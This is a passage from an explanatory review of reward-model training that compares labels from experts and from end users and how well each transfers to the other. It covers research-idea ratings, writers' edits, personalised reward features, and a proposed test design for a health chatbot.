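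The PhD researchers gave every idea a single score from −2 to +2. The main part of the training loss teaches the reward model to rank the five ideas for a request. It converts the researcher's scores and the model's predicted scores into percentage shares, then penalises the difference between the two sets. If a researcher scores five ideas 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, the target shares are about 85%, 12%, 1.6%, 1.6% and 0.2%. A researcher's strictness cancels out in this part, as it does in Bradley-Terry training. A second part, with a tenth of the weight, penalises the distance between the predicted and actual scores. It squares small errors but not large ones, so a few very bad predictions can't dominate training.

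The researchers tested the reward models on 80 requests held out of the training data. The table shows how often each model ranked two ideas for the same request in the same order as the researcher, excluding pairs the researcher scored equally. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model trained on | Matched PhD 1 | Matched PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.56% | 74.64% |
| PhD 2 | 74.67% | 79.96% |
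| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.11% | 61.96% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.49% | 52.97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.44% | 45.81% |

Scores were 1.9 points lower for PhD 1 and 5.3 points lower for PhD 2 when the other PhD's reward model was used. Neither gap has a confidence interval, but the intervals for two comparisons between AI raters extended about 3 points each way, so the smaller gap could easily be chance and the larger one probably isn't. Gu and colleagues also used these 80 requests to choose which saved version of each reward model to keep, which probably gave the matched models a slight advantage.

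The reward models trained on AI ratings did much worse, at 45.81% to 67.11%. This comparison is less controlled, because those models were also given a literature review that the PhD-trained models weren't. Transfer also differed by direction. The model trained on PhD 1 matched Haiku's order 71.7% of the time, but the model trained on Haiku matched PhD 1's order only 54.4% of the time. A developer who has measured transfer from experts to users therefore can't assume the same figure in the other direction.

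The good transfer between the PhDs may not reflect shared taste in research. The ideas came from five language models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Sol. If both PhDs usually preferred the strongest model's ideas, a reward model could predict both PhDs' preferences just by recognising that model's writing style. A useful baseline would rank the ideas only by which model produced them.

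Two people are enough to show that one researcher's labels sometimes predict another's almost as well as the other's own labels would, but not how often this happens. However many ideas they rate, two people make only one pair, whereas ten would make 45. Gu and colleagues don't state the PhDs' fields, but an earlier pilot used two students from their own lab. If the main study also used two students from that lab, their shared training could have made the transfer look better than it would be between strangers. The requests also ranged from mathematics to law and education, so neither PhD can have been an expert on most of them.

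#### From reward models to policies

Even if a reward model predicts both groups' preferences on existing pairs well, one group may not like what a policy trained on it produces. The Gemini and Haiku reward models each predicted the other rater's preferences to within about a point of that rater's own model. Gu and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward model and had Gemini and Haiku compare the resulting ideas. Each rater preferred the policy trained on its own reward model in 19 of 30 comparisons. The combined 38 out of 60 is only borderline evidence, but it is what we'd expect if optimisation magnifies small differences between reward models.

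Each PhD compared ideas from the policy trained for them with ideas from GPT-4.1, but did not judge the policy trained for the other PhD. One preferred their own policy's ideas in 19 of 30 cases and the other in 17 of 30, and both results could be due to chance.

### A reward model trained on writers' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on AI-generated paragraphs that professional writers had edited. The dataset has 1,282 paragraphs, each with a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The best version of the model learned both to pick the edited paragraph and to predict the scores.

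The researchers then recruited nine professional writers through mailing lists of American creative-writing programmes. The writers ranked three versions of each of 100 AI drafts: the original, a randomly chosen AI edit, and the edit, out of up to 20, that the reward model scored highest. The reward model agreed with the writers on 66% of pairs, and on 72.2% when its scores for the two versions differed by more than one point. Agreement with an individual writer rose from 55% when the scores were within half a point to 80% when they were more than three points apart.

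The edit the reward model scored highest had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. Both edits came from the same editing model, so the gap between them comes from the reward model's choice, not from editing in general. This is good evidence that the reward model transfers from one set of trained writers to another with similar training.

The researchers tested the reward model on a benchmark they assembled from five datasets. Its accuracy ranged from 67.3% to 99.8% on the four with expert labels, but was 51.0% on the fifth, which has 1,959 comparisons labelled by crowdworkers and other users of a public voting site. The study didn't recruit general readers, so this fifth dataset is its nearest thing to a test on them.

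The crowd's choices were hard for every system to predict, but the best one, OpenAI's o3, reached 59.6% accuracy. With this many comparisons the margin of error is about 2 points, so the votes did contain a pattern that the edit-trained model missed. The model may have missed it because the voters had different tastes from the writers, or because some of the texts were 2,500 words long, while the training paragraphs had at most 400.

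The 99.8% score came from pairs of human and AI texts in which the human text was always labelled better. An AI detector scored 100% on the same pairs, so recognising AI writing was enough to score well. A reward model that relied on this could fail badly with general readers, who chose prompted AI text over human text 57% of the time in the fiction study. A model that always ranked the human text first would have matched their choices only 43% of the time.

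### Fitting a shared model to a new person

A developer doesn't have to choose between one reward model for everyone and a separate one for each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, split the reward into features that everyone shares and weights that belong to one person:

reward for a person = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + …

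This looks like the weighted sum of criteria described earlier, but nobody names or rates the features. Training infers them from many people's choices, each marked with an anonymous label for the person who made it. For a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights.

Suppose training produces two features that happen to correspond to plain language and detail. A physician weights them equally, while a patient weights plain language three times as heavily as detail.

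| | Plain language | Detail | Physician's reward (weights 1 and 1) | Patient's reward (weights 3 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Answer B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The physician prefers answer B by 1 reward point, and the patient prefers answer A by the same margin. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each chooses their own preferred answer about 73% of the time.

The developer doesn't know the patient's weights and has to infer them from her choices. Answer A leads by 1 on plain language and trails by 2 on detail. If she chooses it, she probably weights plain language more than twice as heavily as detail. If she then rejects an answer that leads by 1 on plain language but trails by 4 on detail, she probably weights plain language less than four times as heavily as detail. Together, the two choices suggest a ratio between 2 and 4, but people choose inconsistently, so the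 developer needs more choices to be confident.

This works only if the original raters differed in their preferences. If every physician in the rater pool weighted plain language and detail equally, their choices would depend only on the sum of the two. Training could then produce a single combined feature, on which answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 4. Any positive weight on that feature would favour B, while a negative weight would favour A but wrongly predict that the patient dislikes plain language. A uniform panel of experts may therefore be a poor basis for a model meant to adapt to other people.

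Similarly, Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained without regard to who gave each label, and found that refitting its last layer to each new person worked no better than leaving the layer unchanged.

#### Results on held-out users

With their own method, accuracy on 500 new users rose with the number of example choices from each user:

| Examples per new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
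| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

These users were simulated. Each one liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs, and always chose the answer with the higher total score. The method assumes that preferences are weighted sums of features, which was true of these users by design, so the test was easier than it would be with people.

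Real people seem harder to predict than simulated users. PRISM is a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their preferences between the replies. In *P-GenRM* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned reward model correctly predicted PRISM participants' preferences 63.3% of the time, and a language model used as a judge without further training did so 52.0% of the time. The tasks also differ, so the gap from 76.6% isn't due only to using real rather than simulated users.

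#### More raters or more labels?

Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on how far a reward model's performance on its training data can differ from its performance on the whole population. With enough raters, the bound is roughly proportional to:

√((W / n + B) / m)

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of labels from each. W is how much the reward model's error varies from label to label for one person, and B is how much its average error varies between people. Adding raters shrinks both parts, but adding labels per rater shrinks only the W part.

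Suppose W is 0.2, B is 0.05, and a developer can afford 4,000 labels. The expression comes to 0.112 with 4 raters giving 1,000 labels each, and to 0.017, less than a sixth as much, with 200 raters giving 20 each. This is a strong argument for recruiting more people, even if each labels less.

The proof assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve. Adding physicians to a panel makes it a better sample of physicians, but not of patients. When Barreto and colleagues drew simulated raters and users from different populations, the adaptive model lost accuracy, though much less than an ordinary one did.

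### When users state what they want

Sometimes the developer doesn't need to infer a user's preference because the prompt states it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models account for such stated preferences. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. The prompt was then rewritten once for each response, so that each version had a different best response. For a question about armed robbery, one version asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a community workshop.

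The best of 24 reward models ordered 69.97% of pairs correctly. The best score for picking the right response out of four was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. Rewording a prompt without changing the preference affected the rankings. The model with the best pair accuracy ranked the four responses identically for all three wordings only 57.95% of the time.

A reward model could therefore serve different audiences badly even if the prompt describes them. But these results concern style only, and no users took part. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and the researchers checked a fifth of the data by hand. Real users might accept some of the rankings counted as wrong. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that general reward models do poorly on user-specific preferences, and that larger models aren't reliably better at them.

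### Whose labels should decide?

A developer building a health chatbot could take all its labels from physicians, take them all from patients, or divide the criteria between them.

The strongest argument for using physicians' labels throughout is that patients can't penalise faults they can't recognise, such as a wrong dose in a friendly answer. Physicians' labels also produce a single reward, so developers don't have to decide which judgements are medical and which are matters of taste.

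The main objection is that physicians would also decide questions on which they have no special authority. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians compared a medically trained model with the model it started from, in 97 conversations with simulated patients. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases, but the two models did not differ significantly in factual accuracy, so the clinicians must have been responding mostly to other qualities. Some of these were probably clinical, but patients might have judged others differently, and the study collected no ratings from patients.

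One advantage of relying on users' preferences throughout is that users know why they asked their questions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that they are also better placed than hired annotators to judge the answers. They are the people the product is for, and there are far more of them than a developer could hire. However, users can miss serious errors and have little reason to label carefully.

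The paper addresses careless labelling by showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, so the method keeps labels from users who do and drops those from users who seem to choose at random. This could also exclude people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's answers about half the time, perhaps because those answers are simpler. The method also doesn't address errors that even attentive users can't detect.

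#### Dividing the criteria

The third option is to collect labels for correctness and safety from experts, and labels for clarity and tone from the audience. Each group then judges what it knows best, and the reward model is less likely to confuse correctness with style. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes how this confusion can arise when researchers use short reference answers as the preferred responses and a model's longer answers as the rejected ones. The model learns to tell them apart by style, and its medical accuracy doesn't improve. Separate labels for correctness would help to expose this problem, especially on pairs of answers with the same style.

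Asking users how much they know can work better than guessing what they want. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions and rated two answers to each. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the standard answer and 4.36 for one adjusted to the student's stated level of expertise. These averages don't show that novices want simple answers.

*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) found that expert-level answers went with higher satisfaction at every level of user expertise. The study covered 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which 63.9% of users were novices. Novices wrote more when the answers were closer to their own level, which could mean that they were more engaged or that they had more to clear up. A language model estimated both expertise and satisfaction, and it may simply have rated better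 answers as more expert. Still, simplifying every answer for lay users could easily make a product worse for them.

Some evidence suggests that combining the two kinds of reward works. Gu and colleagues combined the taste reward with penalties for ideas that a separate judge model found unfaithful to the literature, unoriginal, infeasible, unimportant or incoherent. When they removed these penalties from the policy trained for Terra, Terra chose the full version in 69 of 76 comparisons. When they removed the taste reward instead, Terra chose the full version in 51 of 76. Terra's taste, as the reward model had learned it, was evidently a poor guide without the quality checks. All the judges were language models, so the experiment is only an analogy for experts and patients.

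The main objection to dividing the criteria is that they overlap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) lists shared decision-making and the expression of uncertainty among the qualities that may need human judgment, and both belong partly to each group. For example, removing "in most cases" from a sentence makes it clearer to a patient but less accurate to a physician.

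The correct recommendation can depend on the patient. One person with a serious illness may want to live as long as possible, while another may want to stay out of hospital. Physicians can say which treatments are medically reasonable, but they can't choose between them without knowing what the patient wants. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four language models on such decisions. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness.

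A developer can handle much of the overlap by using expert labels as a minimum standard. The experts' reward model rejects answers that are unsafe or wrong, and the audience's reward model ranks the rest. The physician's preference for including "in most cases" then prevails where leaving it out would be dangerous, and otherwise the patient's preference for short sentences does. But if the experts' reward model accepts some appealing but wrong answers, training on the audience's reward will push the policy towards them.

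### How to measure transfer directly

A reward model that does well on one dataset may not do well on another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on labels from weaker models and tested them on several preference datasets. One reward model outperformed its weaker teacher on the dataset it was trained on and on a second dataset, but did worse than the teacher on a third. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model trained on physicians' labels serves patients therefore has to test it with patients.

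The test should start with physicians and patients answering the same question about the same outputs. The developer should hold back some prompts and some people from each group, train one reward model on the remaining physicians and another on the remaining patients, and test both models on the held-back people and prompts. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits people this way, dividing 1,287 PRISM participants equally into those the model learns from and those it has to adapt to. The two reward models should start from the same language model, be given the same information and use the same number of raters and labels. The developer should use a third set of people and prompts to decide when to stop training.

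Suppose the results are as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Reward model trained on | Matches new physicians | Matches new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 75% | 61% |
| Patients | 66% | 64% |

A reward model trained on physicians' labels matches new patients' preferences 61% of the time, compared with 64% for a model trained on patients' labels. The physicians' model is 14 points less accurate on patients than on physicians, but only 3 of those points come from using physicians' labels. The other 11 arise because patients' preferences are harder to predict, whichever group supplies the labels. For the same reason, disagreement between rater pools should be compared with disagreement within each pool.

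If the two reward models choose different answers on 30% of pairs, the developer needs about 2,600 test comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap in accuracy, and more if each person supplies many of the comparisons. *TIGER* had at most 800 pairs of ideas across its 80 test requests.

The developer should repeat the test for each criterion. If physicians' labels for accuracy and patients' labels for tone both predict what the other group prefers, there is little need to divide the criteria, but if only tone fails to transfer, the division is clearly justified. MultiPref already has the data for a rough version of this test. As Kaufmann and colleagues describe, its expert and crowd annotators gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Researchers could train on the experts' labels and test on the crowdworkers', although crowdworkers aren't the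 same as patients and most of the prompts aren't medical.

The last step is to train a policy on each reward model and have new physicians and patients compare the outputs without knowing which policy wrote them. Existing datasets can't replace this step. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which uses much the same design as reward features, points out that researchers can't ask the people in an old dataset about newly written responses. Researchers usually ask a language model instead, and it may favour the majority's taste.

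Physicians should also check the new outputs for errors, whichever policy the patients prefer. If patients like both policies equally but the policy trained on patients' labels makes more mistakes, the physicians' labels are the better choice. If patients clearly prefer the policy trained on their own labels and it makes no more mistakes, relying on physicians alone gives patients outputs they like less without improving accuracy.
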